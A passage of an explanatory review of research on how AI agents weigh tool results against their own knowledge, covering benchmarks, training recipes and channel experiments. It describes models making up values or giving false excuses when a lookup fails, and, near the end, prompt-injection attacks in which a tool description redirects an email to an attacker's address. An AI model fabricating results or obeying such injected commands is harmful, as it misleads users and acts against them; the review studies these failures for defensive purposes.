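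These results don't refute the later ones, because the task was different. Cheng and colleagues showed a model both of its answers and asked it to choose, whereas an agent at work normally sees only the tool's answer and has to notice the conflict itself. They also used disagreements that arose naturally, so they didn't control how plausible the wrong answers were. Their results still count against the idea that small models always defer to tools.

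### Telling models to be more careful

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be more careful with tool results, and Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on six models. "Compare" told the model to weigh a tool result against its own knowledge. "Verify" told it to make one more, substantially different check if the two conflicted. "Disclose" told it to report any conflict to the user. In the table, accuracy is how often the model was right when the tool result was correct, and adoption is how often it repeated a plausible error from the tool.

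| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

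"Compare" worked best for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models doubt correct results. Most of the resulting loss of accuracy in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. "Verify" caused almost no such loss, but its benefit varied greatly. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of wrong code output from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not reduce that model's trust in search results.

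"Verify" might do better in ordinary use. In the search test, a second query returned the same wrong answer as the first, so even an agent that checked carefully could not have found contrary evidence.

Varlamov and colleagues found steeper trade-offs in small models. They count a remedy as successful only if a model keeps more of its correct answers without following correct tools less often. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.1 8B kept a correct answer in 9.3% of cases and followed a correct tool in 87.8%. Telling it to trust its own knowledge when confident raised the share of correct answers kept to 50.6% but lowered the share of correct tools followed to 79.4%. Telling it to state any conflict, and to answer "unknown" if it couldn't tell which side was right, lowered the share of correct tools followed to 23.5%.

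The instruction to trust its own knowledge also made Llama less likely to decline to answer when the tool returned an error message. Llama declined 89.3% of the time without the instruction, but with it declined only 29.7% of the time and answered the rest. This makes the instruction a poor choice for a model that could correctly answer fewer than a third of the questions on its own. Gemma 2 9B responded better to the instruction. It kept 25.0% of its correct answers, up from 4.8%, and followed correct tool results as often as before, though it also declined less often after an error.

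The supplier of a tool can also label its results. Yang and colleagues attached a source or a reliability rating to each wrong search result and told the models to take it into account. A "low reliability" label reduced the average adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.3%, while the rate with a "high reliability" label was 74.9%. The name of the source made even less difference, with adoption at 72.2% for results labelled Reuters and 71.1% for those labelled as coming from the social network X. The labels had no significant effect when the models weren't told to consider them.

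A model that gave proper weight to the low-reliability label should have gone back to its own answer far more often than this. A "low" label may also make a model reject correct results, but Yang and colleagues labeled only wrong ones, so the test couldn't measure how often this happens.

### Tools that return nothing usable

In most of the tests so far, the tool returned something that looked like an answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when the tool returns nothing usable. The questions ask for a value from a fictional internal system, such as a bank balance or a stock level. The model must call the tool, but retrying never produces a usable value. The model can't know the answer from training either, so the only honest response is to say that the lookup failed.

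Suppose the agent requests the balance of an account and receives the status "ok" with the value "#Zx!!". Sethi and colleagues count the response as dishonest if the model makes up a balance, passes on "#Zx!!" as the balance, or declines with a false excuse, such as a policy against viewing accounts. Most of their tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model from Google, with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the value returned by the tool. It gave a dishonest response to 14.1% of 688 questions, but the rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

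| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the required field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable value | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

When the status was "error", the model honestly reported the failure every time. When the status was "ok", it had to infer that the lookup had failed, and it did worst when a placeholder appeared where the value belonged. The 45.3% includes answers that passed on the placeholder, so it is not a rate of invented values. The model rarely made false excuses with this prompt.

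The sentence in the prompt that emphasizes the tool result explains only part of this, since the overall rate was still 10.2% without it. Three other models also gave more fabricated answers with the sentence than without it. The evidence for the sharp split between "error" and "ok" comes mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader was a model from the same family, and the experimenters checked it against one person's labels for 30 responses.

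The small models in MemToC also usually declined to answer when the tool reported that its service was unavailable, but accepted most wrong answers that looked normal. How often they declined depended on the type of error. Qwen2.5-7B declined 89% of the time after a "service unavailable" message and 43% after a timeout or a permission error.

Models' trust in a tool result therefore depends on whether it looks like a successful answer to the call, so they don't treat every result as ground truth. They were less ready to name "11" as chancellor than Olaf Scholz, and reversed signs in the code test made them less likely to accept the result. They readily accept a wrong value of the right type, and an "ok" status can make them more likely to accept even an empty placeholder.

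This suggests developers could prevent some fabrication without changing the model if the surrounding software turned a useless "ok" into an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues propose this but didn't test it. They did test adding instructions to the prompt that list the kinds of result that count as failures and require the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before it answers. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

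Telling the model to verify the result was less effective, leaving the rate at 4.5% or 6.5% depending on whether the new instruction replaced the old one or was added to it. Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the named failure state, which gives the model something to write instead of an answer. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

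Ordinary software can also read the status line and stop an agent before it acts on a failed lookup. But every question in this benchmark had a failed result, so the test can't measure how often the status line would lead a model to report a failure when the tool had worked.

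## How training could teach models to rely on tool results

A model can learn to rely on tool results even if no one intends to teach it that. If the tools in training are nearly always right, and training rewards correct final answers, a model that repeats what its tools return will score well. Published training recipes do reward correct answers, and some use tools that cannot be wrong. Such training may have caused the trust that Yang and colleagues and Varlamov and colleagues measured, but this is still an inference, because the fine-tuning experiments that come closest to testing it gave mixed results.

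A model first learns to continue text, then goes through further stages called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides these into supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example responses; preference fine-tuning, where it learns which responses people prefer; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training recipes for tool use rely mainly on supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

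### Keeping the traces that worked

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good tool use. For Toolformer (2023), Schick and colleagues at Meta used a model to create them. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, software ran them, and a filter kept the calls whose results helped the model predict the next words. In one example, the text says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator call that returns 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict.

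The filter kept a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

Here L⁺ is the model's loss on the following text when given the call and its result. Loss measures prediction error, and is high when the model gave the actual words a low probability. L⁻ is the loss without the result, either with no call or with the call alone, whichever is lower. The threshold τ sets how much the result must lower the loss.

If a faulty calculator had returned 0.35, the example would normally have failed this test, because 0.35 doesn't help to predict "29%". The examples that passed therefore tend to show a tool result followed by text that agrees with it.

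Later pipelines usually check the final answer instead. In *Tool-Star*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, attempt about 90,000 questions with a search engine and a code interpreter. They kept the traces (full records of the reasoning, tool calls, results and answer) that ended in a correct answer. To add variety, they also took reasoning the model had written without tools and inserted hints to use one, either after the answer or in place of words such as "maybe" and "not sure". Some of the examples therefore show the model turning to a tool where it had expressed doubt.

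Dong and colleagues then sorted the questions by whether the model could answer them without tools. If it could, they kept a trace without tool calls, so that the model wouldn't learn to make unnecessary ones. If it succeeded only with tools, they kept the trace that used them. If it failed both ways, they saved the question for reinforcement learning. This left about 54,000 examples for fine-tuning.

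The sorting is a sensible way to save calls, but it removes the cases that the override rate measures, where the model knows the answer and the tool returns something wrong. The chosen example contained no tool result if the model knew the answer, and the filter discarded traces in which a wrong tool result led to a wrong answer. A trace could still show the model recovering from a bad result, for example by searching again with different words, but only on a question it had failed to answer without tools.

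Dong and colleagues also discarded traces with more than five tool calls and traces that repeated an identical call. Most of these were probably wasteful, but the rule against repeated calls would also remove a trace in which the model reran a program because the output looked wrong.

### What the loss mask leaves out

During fine-tuning, training raises the probability of the tokens in each example, but not of all of them. A setting called the loss mask excludes the tokens that came from a tool. Suppose an example shows an agent looking up the Northfield invoice and reporting the amount. In simplified form, with most of the words left out, the tokens and their mask values would be:

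| Token | Source | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| search | model | 1 |
| Northfield | model | 1 |
| amount | tool | 0 |
| due | tool | 0 |
| 480 | tool | 0 |
| they | model | 1 |
| billed | model | 1 |
| 480 | model | 1 |

If xₜ is the token at position t and mₜ is its mask value, the loss for the example is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ.

The number 480 appears twice. The model has little chance of predicting it the first time, since it hasn't yet seen the amount. If it gave 480 a probability of 0.001, that token's loss would be about 6.9, but the mask multiplies this by zero. The second time, the email is already in the context. If the model now gives 480 a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.51, and training pushes the probability up. This teaches the model to write the amount an email tool has returned, without teaching it what Northfield charges.

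The mask therefore stops the model from learning to produce tool results, but the model still learns how to respond to them. The same rule applies in reinforcement learning. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count only model-generated tokens when updating the model, on the grounds that retrieved text doesn't reflect the model's own decisions.

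Dong and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 3-billion-parameter model twice, with and without masking the search results and program output. Without the mask, the reward soon collapsed to −1, the score their system gives to badly formatted responses. They say that earlier work with a single tool had not run into this problem, and suggest that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. The experiment is a good argument for using a mask, but it doesn't show whether masking changes how much a model trusts tool results. Dong and colleagues compared how training progressed, and did not give the two versions false results to see which one relied on more of them.

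Masking also doesn't create trust by itself. The model learns from how the training examples respond to the tool result. If the example had continued "the purchase order says $48, so this bill looks wrong", training with the same mask would have taught the model to question the email. Yang and colleagues and Varlamov and colleagues both masked the tool results in their own supervised fine-tuning, and the models became more trusting in some cases and less trusting in others.

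### Rewarding the final answer

Ye, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models to search Google, with the reward

r = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × format.

The reward combines an accuracy score and a format score, and α sets the balance between them. Accuracy is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The format score starts at 1 and loses points for faults such as a missing answer or answering without a search, so a model that already knows the answer loses reward if it doesn't search.

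Tool-Star's reward is similar. A correct, well-formed answer scores 1, with a bonus of 0.1 if the model used both search and code. A wrong but well-formed answer scores 0. The bonus and the search penalty encourage the model to call tools, which is different from trusting the results. But they mean the model will usually have a tool result in its context when it answers, and neither reward gives credit for checking that result or reporting a conflict.

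Both teams used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and training compares each attempt with the group. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where Rᵢ is the reward for the attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

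Suppose a tool result contradicts the model's memory, and in eight attempts the model gives the tool's answer six times and its own twice. If the tool is right, the six attempts score 1 and the other two score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the six gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the other two gets about −1.73. If the model's memory is right, the advantages have the same sizes but opposite signs.

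Summed over the group, the push towards the tool in one case is as strong as the push away from it in the other (6 × 0.58 and 2 × 1.73 both come to about 3.5). What the model learns in the long run depends on which case comes up more often. If all eight attempts give the same answer, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question about which source to believe.

### When deferring pays

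A short calculation shows how lopsided these conflicts can be. Let t be the probability that the tool is right and m the probability that the model's memory is right, and assume that their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the tool is

t(1 − m) / [t(1 − m) + (1 − t)m].

If a tool is right 98% of the time and a model's memory is right 55% of the time, only the tool is right on 44.1% of questions and only the memory is right on 1.1%. When just one of them is right, it is therefore the tool 97.6% of the time. The 98% is an assumption, but 55% is realistic for search, since the 14 models that Yang and colleagues tested answered 54.7% of the search questions correctly without a tool.

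The table also includes "Always defer", the accuracy of a model that repeats whatever the tool returns, and "Perfect choice", the accuracy of a model that always picks the right answer when either source has it.

| Tool right | Memory right | Tool's share of conflicts | Always defer | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 55% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 86.5% |
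| 98% | 93.6% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 93.6% | 38.1% | 90.0% | 99.4% |

When the tool and the model's memory disagree, the tool is right more often whenever its accuracy, t, is greater than the memory's accuracy, m. If the model has to follow one of them blindly, it is better off trusting a tool that is right only 70% of the time than a memory that is right 55% of the time.

The last two columns matter more for training. With a 98% reliable tool, a model that always defers scores only 1.1 points below the best possible. Learning when to doubt the tool would be hard and would add almost nothing to the score. If the same model is then used with tools that are right 70% of the time, that skill would add 16.5 points, but training would have done little to reward it.

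In practice, errors are rarely independent. A search engine and a model may both repeat the same mistake from a popular web page. Shared mistakes make deference look even better in training, because they remove cases where the model's memory is right and the tool is wrong. If both were wrong on 1.4% of questions instead of the 0.9% that independence implies, the share of conflicts in which the tool is right would rise from 97.6% to 98.6%.

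The 55% figure is also an average across questions, and a model may be nearly certain of one answer and guessing at the next. Suppose it is right 99.5% of the time when it is nearly certain. If it then disagrees with a tool that is right 98% of the time, and exactly one of them is right, the tool would be the right one only about 20% of the time, so the model should keep its own answer. Reward could teach this too, but such conflicts would arise on only about 2.5% of the questions the model is nearly certain about, so training would rarely reinforce it.

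### What the tools return in training

Whether real training resembles the 98% case depends on the environment, meaning the tasks, tools and scoring used in training. Some environments use the live web. Ye, Zhao and colleagues gave their models Google's top three documents for each query, and Dong and colleagues retrieved ten pages from Bing. These results must have contained some errors, but the questions were well suited to a search engine. Ye, Zhao and colleagues took theirs from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages that contain the answer.

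On five sets of difficult questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer 19.8% of the time when it answered directly, and 49.1% after training with search. The improvement shows how much reward a model could earn by using search results. It reflects better searching and reasoning as well as the information found, so it doesn't measure how reliable the results were.

Other environments simulate the tools. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a customer service agent for a simulated shop, where tool calls read and change a database of customers and orders. To make a new task, a language model first makes a series of tool calls that achieves some goal, then writes a customer request that those calls would satisfy. The main reward depends on whether the database ends up in the required state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

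The tools in this environment are always right, because the database that answers the agent's queries is also used to judge its work. Doubting an order record could only hurt the agent's performance. The training still raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on the retail tasks of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer service agents, from 66.4% to 74.9%.

SENTINEL also analyses the agent's failed attempts and writes new tasks that target the same weaknesses. Wang, Lu and colleagues mention weaknesses such as choosing the wrong item, leaving out a required action and breaking shop policy. The records are never false, so this analysis could not reveal that an agent trusts them too much unless someone added false ones.

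Developers train models on hostile text, as in OpenAI's instruction hierarchy training, but in this training they score the model on which instructions it follows, not on which claims it treats as true.

These recipes come from research on small models. Lambert notes that large technology companies often keep their most advanced research private, and the environments used to train commercial agents may contain far more or far fewer tool errors.

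### Fine-tuning on wrong results

If training on reliable tools produces trust, training on unreliable ones should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried this with web search on three open models. They trained adapters, small sets of added weights, and tested each trained model on the 418 search questions from their main experiment. They compared four recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning on 194 successful traces in which the search results were correct.
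- The same fine-tuning with 64 more traces, in which a model resisted false results.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each of the 327 pairs followed a false result, and the preferred response resisted it.
- GRPO on 452 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted version of the search results, with a reward for the correct answer.

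The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points. Adoption is how often the model adopts plausible errors, so a negative number is an improvement. Accuracy is measured with correct search results.

| Recipe | Measure | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results only | adoption | −1.2 | +12.1 | −6.1 |
| | accuracy | −1.2 | −11.0 | −7.2 |
| With resistance added | adoption | −4.5 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
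| | accuracy | −2.2 | −8.9 | −3.6 |
| DPO | adoption | −4.7 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| | accuracy | −1.7 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| GRPO | adoption | −2.5 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| | accuracy | −0.7 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

DPO was the only recipe that lowered adoption in all three models. Its largest cut was 4.7 points, in Qwen, which still repeated 78.4% of plausible errors. The changes in the other two models could be noise, since their 95% intervals include zero. The intervals for all three GRPO results, two of which were increases, also include zero.

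GRPO may have failed because the models knew fewer than half the answers to the training questions. Half of the training prompts contained false search results, although in an eighth of the prompts only one result out of five was false. By the calculation above, a model whose memory is right 55% of the time should rely on it over a tool that is right half the time. But if the model's memory was right less than half the time, relying on the tool would still have produced more correct answers.

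The group comparison may also have provided too little training signal, because each question got only four attempts. If a model repeats a plausible error 83% of the time, as the original Qwen model did in the test, all four attempts will repeat it on nearly half of the questions or more. All four then score zero, so the model learns nothing from the questions where it is most likely to repeat the error.

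The first recipe comes closest to testing whether training on reliable tools teaches models to trust them, since its examples contain only correct results. Adoption rose sharply in GPT-OSS-20B, fell in Gemma and hardly changed in Qwen. This is weak evidence either way, because the models had already learned to use tools before the experiment and the training set had only 194 examples. Qwen had also generated all the traces, so the other two models were trained to imitate another model's style, and both lost a lot of accuracy even with correct results.

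Yang and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. The student, Gemma 4 12B, wrote answers to search results, of which 10%, 25% or 80% were corrupted, depending on the version. Adoption rose slightly in all three versions, from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%. The trained versions received the planted error in far fewer cases than the original, 91 to 180 compared with 359, so the adoption rates cover different sets of questions. The loss of accuracy is reason enough not to use the method in this form.

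### Learning whom to believe

Varlamov and colleagues had more success with a different design. They made two training examples from each question, one in which the tool returned the right answer and one in which it returned a plausible wrong one. The target was the right answer in both, so a model that always believed the tool or always rejected it would fail half the time. They trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

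The table shows the changes in percentage points for the four small instruction-tuned models. "Kept" is how often a model kept a correct answer when the tool was wrong, and "followed" is how often it accepted a correct tool result when its own answer was wrong.

| Model | Method | Kept | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | supervised | +14.3 | no significant change |
| | DPO | +5.8 | no significant change |
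| Gemma 2 9B | supervised | +17.0 | +5.6 |
| | DPO | +9.3 | no significant change |
| Qwen2.5 7B | supervised | no improvement | +5.9 |
| | DPO | no significant change | no significant change |
| Mistral 7B | supervised | +41.8 | −27.6 |
| | DPO | +6.0 | −4.5 |

Gemma improved on both measures after supervised fine-tuning, so it became better at distinguishing correct tool results from wrong ones. Mistral mostly became more likely to reject tool results in general. It kept many more correct answers but also rejected many correct results. Qwen followed the tool more often, whether the tool was right or wrong. All four models received the same kind of training, so a method that works on one can't be assumed to work on another.

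Another drawback of the training was that seven of the eight trained versions declined to answer less often than before when the tool returned an error message. Mistral's rate of declining fell by 57.7 points after supervised fine-tuning. The training examples always contained a right answer, which may have taught the models to answer even when they had no basis for doing so.

In an earlier version of the experiment, DPO seemed to help Llama keep 24 points more of its correct answers. Some of that gain came from overlap between the training and test questions. A model that has seen the answer in training can reject a false tool result without having learned anything about when to trust tools. After Varlamov and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark and kept related questions together in either the training half or the test half, the gain was 5.8 points.

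Some of the skill carried over to new material. On a separate set of questions with false information attached, Gemma's DPO version kept 78.1% of its correct answers, compared with 66.9% before training. But the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 28.2% to 20.6%.

Both teams used small adapters and a few hundred examples. Their results show that brief extra training doesn't reliably undo a model's trust in tools. They leave open what would happen if a developer included false results throughout the much longer training that teaches a model to use tools.

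### Other explanations

Models might trust tool results because of how they learn to continue text, rather than because of any training with tools. Text is usually consistent with itself. If a document gives a name in one sentence, the next sentence normally uses the same name, so a model learns to stay consistent with what it has read. It could carry this habit over to tool results and prefer what it has just read to what it remembers.

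Varlamov and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned to continue text but had not been instruction-tuned. On 103 questions that the model could answer correctly, it kept its answer only 20.6% of the time when the tool returned a plausible wrong one. So the model already had a strong preference for the tool's answer before instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning seems to have increased this reliance. With the same prompt wording, the instruction-tuned version kept 9.3% of its correct answers, and a comparison on matched questions confirmed that the base model kept more. When the wrong answer was implausible, such as a person from another century, the base model kept its own answer more often (40.8% of the time), while implausibility made no significant difference for the instruction-tuned models.

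This comparison has weaknesses. The base model often failed to follow the answer format, and gave enough usable answers with only one of the three wordings. It kept the most correct answers of the five models in this version of the benchmark, but the fewest in an earlier version. Meta also trained the instruction-tuned version to call tools, so the comparison can't show whether the extra deference came from learning to follow instructions or from learning to use tools.

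A general preference for text in context also doesn't easily explain why models differ so much when all of them are given false text. In Yang and colleagues' code test, the four OpenAI models gave up between 49.1% and 60.2% of their correct answers. Both Gemma models gave up 14.9%, and the two Gemini models gave up 7.1% and 20.7%. Muse Glimmer gave up 4.7% with the code executor but 59.1% with search. The grouping by developer suggests that something in each company's training matters, though the companies' models also differ in design and in the text they first learned from.

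More training does not always make models trust tool results more. Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3, each in a standard version and in one that reasons at length before it answers. In the search test, the override rate was 75.2% for the smaller standard model and 38.5% for its reasoning counterpart, compared with 66.4% and 44.1% for the larger pair. The reasoning versions also gave up fewer correct answers in the code test, but did no better with the sub-agent. Some of the difference may come from the extra time to check a result rather than from their training.

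Deferring to tools may also be reasonable. GPT-5.4 nano got 93.6% of arithmetic problems right on its own, but if it expects a code executor to be right 98% of the time, it should still side with the executor in 77% of conflicts. In the experiment, it gave up 60.2% of its correct answers. Judged only by how often it deferred, the model would not have been too trusting if the executor had worked, but the experiment used one that didn't, without telling the model.

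This defence doesn't explain why the models so rarely reported a conflict to the user. A careful person who accepted a calculator's result over their own would still mention that the two disagreed. But a reward that depends only on the final answer would not train a model to do this.

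## Experiments that put the same text in different channels

Experimenters test whether models believe tool results because of the channel or the content by putting the same text in a tool result and in a user message, then comparing the responses. Models accepted false search results about equally from a tool and from a user, but accepted false calculations far more often from a tool. Commands, by contrast, usually had less effect in a tool result than in a user message.

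### False facts from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues gave six of their 14 models plausible false content in three ways. In the tool version, the agent called the tool and received the false result. In the user version, the agent had no tools and the user supplied the content. The user introduced five search results with "Here's what I found online:", presented the sub-agent's summaries as reports from someone they had asked, and, for code, stated the wrong number. The third version put the same material under the heading "Context:", as many programs do when they add retrieved documents to a prompt.

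| Content | Measure | From a tool | From the user | Under "Context:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | adoption | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| | override | 66.7% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Sub-agent summaries | adoption | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| | override | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Code output | adoption | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| | override | 39.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

On matching questions, the models adopted false search results 1.6 percentage points more often when the user supplied them than when the tool did, and false summaries 2.3 points less often. Both differences could be noise. The "Context:" heading raised adoption of false search results by 6.8 points, which is hard to attribute to noise. So there is no sign that, on average, models adopt a false search result more often because a tool returned it.

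In the search test, the channel affected two models in opposite directions. Gemma 4 31B adopted 66.0% of the false search results when they came from the tool and 83.7% when they came from the user. GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4% from the tool and 74.5% from the user. The other four models showed no clear difference.

When the tool was a code executor, all six models trusted it more than the user. GPT-5.4 nano repeated 60.4% of the wrong numbers from the code executor and 1.0% of those from the user. On average, the six models solved about 86% of the arithmetic problems without help and about 97% when the user gave them the correct number. They used correct numbers from the user and rejected nearly all the wrong ones, but they failed to make this distinction when the numbers came from a tool.

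Yang and colleagues point out that the versions also differ in which tools the agent has and how the interaction unfolds. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference to the tool role. In the search test, agents with a tool wrote their own queries and could search again, while the user version provided one fixed set of results. The tool version also averaged three runs per question, while the others used one.

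The code versions differ in a more important way. With a code executor, the agent had written a program and received a number as its output. In the user version, the agent received only a number and couldn't run code, so it had to work out the answer itself or take the user's word. A model is likely to notice a wrong number if it works through the calculation in writing, but it may never attempt this when it has used a program to do the calculation.

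This can't explain every case. When two Qwen models adopted wrong code output in the main experiment, their reasoning often already contained the correct number, though neither model was among the six in this comparison. A closer match would have the user paste in a program and its false output, so that the number appeared to come from running the program in both versions.

### Changing the description of the source

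Varlamov and colleagues made a smaller change. In their standard prompt, they tell the model that it has called a tool, and show it the tool's output and a formal description of the tool. In another version, they keep the question and the value the same but tell the model that it has retrieved a snippet from a document search. Both versions are plain text within a prompt, so comparing them tests whether the description of the source matters, not whether the tool role does.

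Presenting the value as a retrieved snippet had a clear effect on only two of the five small models. It reduced how often they repeated wrong values, by 35 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 points for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. It also reduced how often they accepted correct values, by 25 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. Llama therefore became less likely to accept any value in the snippet, right or wrong, while Qwen became somewhat better at rejecting wrong values in particular.

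The experiment used a single random seed. Both wordings describe the content as something the model fetched itself, rather than as a fact volunteered by a user.

The standard prompt includes a sentence telling the model that it can't call the tool again. When Varlamov and colleagues removed it, Llama followed correct tool results 9.3 points less often, although the sentence contains no information about the tool's reliability. A ten-point difference between two channels may therefore come from incidental wording.

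The amount of supporting text may matter more than the channel. On a separate set of questions, Gemma 2 9B kept 66.9% of its correct answers when the false information was a bare value, but 31.4% when it was a passage. The two figures cover different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests one reason why search and code results differed so much in the experiment with six models. A false search result contains sentences that support the wrong answer, and those sentences are still there when the result is moved to a user message. A wrong number has little support other than its source.

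### Commands from a tool and from a user

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) ran a similar comparison for commands, testing ten open-weight models on 98 attacks. In one attack, a user asks the model to email John about a meeting. In the tool version, a tool's description contains an instruction to change the recipient to an attacker's address for "secure routing". In the user version, the user asks for the change in their own message. The attack succeeds if the model sends the email to the attacker's address.

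The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. The Safety Asymmetry Score subtracts the rate for the user message from the rate for the tool channel:

SAS = ASR(tool) − ASR(user).

A positive score means that the model obeys the tool channel more often than the user message, and a negative score means the opposite. The tool channel here includes tool descriptions as well as tool results. The command is in a description in 74 of the 98 attacks and in a result in only 24.

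The simple score has a flaw. The user version gave the model no tools, so it couldn't send an email at all, only write about sending one. Syed and Yasaei also had to score the two versions differently, checking for a tool call in one and asking another model to judge the text in the other. They therefore added a user version with the same tools and the same scoring as the tool version, and used it for their main measure:

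SAS_trust = ASR(tool) − ASR(user, with tools).

Llama 3.3 70B shows the difference this makes. It carried out 40.1% of the attacks in the tool channel, 55.1% of those in a user message without tools, and 79.3% of those in a user message with tools. Its simple score is 40.1 − 55.1 = −15.0, and its controlled score is −39.1, calculated from the unrounded rates. Four of the ten models were:

| Model | Tool channel | User, no tools | User, with tools | SAS | SAS_trust |
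|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.3% | 12.2% | 36.7% | +35.0 | +10.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | 37.1% | 16.4% | 35.4% | +20.7 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 55.1% | 79.3% | −15.0 | −39.1 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 41.5% | 16.0% | 83.7% | +25.5 | −42.2 |

When Qwen3 Next had tools, it obeyed commands in the user message twice as often as commands in the tool channel. The simple score makes it appear to favour commands from tools because it tended not to comply with anything when it had no tools.

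With the control in place, seven of the ten models clearly obeyed commands less often in the tool channel than in the user message. GLM 4.6 and GPT-OSS 20B showed no clear difference. Only GPT-OSS 120B obeyed commands more often in the tool channel, by 3 to 18 points (95% interval). When the same tools were available but no message contained an attack, no model took the harmful action, so the commands caused it.

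A user who asks the model to send an email to a different address normally has the right to choose the address, so Llama's 79.3% mostly measures how often it did what its user asked. A negative score is therefore not a weakness, since the instruction hierarchy calls for this difference between the channels. The wording may also differ between the two versions. Syed and Yasaei describe the malicious text as identical in both, but in the email example they print, the user's request is phrased differently from the tool's description.

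They also moved the commands into the system message. Models that they classed as general-purpose carried out 56.5% of the commands there, compared with 77.7% in the user message, although the official ranking gives the system message priority. This is probably because a command in the system message contradicts the address the user gave, while the same command in the user message looks like the user changing their mind. The rate was lowest in the tool channel, at about 41%, which is consistent with the ranking.

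### Models trained for agent work

Syed and Yasaei called a model "agent-native" if its developer's documentation presented tool or agent use as a main goal of its later training. The five agent-native models discounted the tool channel much less than the other five did. Their average controlled score was −11.6, compared with −35.8 for the others.

It would be easy to conclude that training for agent work makes models more obedient to tools. The rates behind the scores point elsewhere:

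| Group | Tool channel | User, with tools | SAS_trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native | 40.9% | 52.5% | −11.6 |
| General-purpose | 41.9% | 77.7% | −35.8 |

The two groups followed instructions in the tool channel almost equally often, but the agent-native models were much more likely to reject a suspicious request in the user message. Training against malicious users could produce this pattern without any change in how a model treats tools.

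The comparison also doesn't show that agent training caused the difference, because nobody trained the same model with and without agent tasks. OpenAI and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, made four of the five agent-native models and none of the general-purpose ones, so something else about those two companies' training could explain the gap. The fifth agent-native model, Qwen3 Next, scored lower than four of the five general-purpose models. A statistical analysis that accounted for model size still found a difference between the groups, but it couldn't separate the effect of agent training from the effects of the developers' other choices.

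The gap is also much smaller for tool results than for tool descriptions. It was 37.0 points in the 50 attacks where a description redirected the model's use of another tool, and 7.3 points in the 24 attacks where the command was in a result.

### Tool descriptions and tool results

Models followed commands in those 50 descriptions far more often than commands in results. The agent-native models carried out 53.3% of the commands in descriptions and 6.7% of those in results, while the general-purpose models carried out 46.0% and 16.7%. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data.

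This is plausible, because a model has to follow a tool's description to call the tool correctly. But the figures don't measure the effect as cleanly as the paper suggests. The paper presents the comparison as the same command in two places, while its appendix shows two sets of attacks with different user requests and commands. Only the available tools and the scoring rule are the same.

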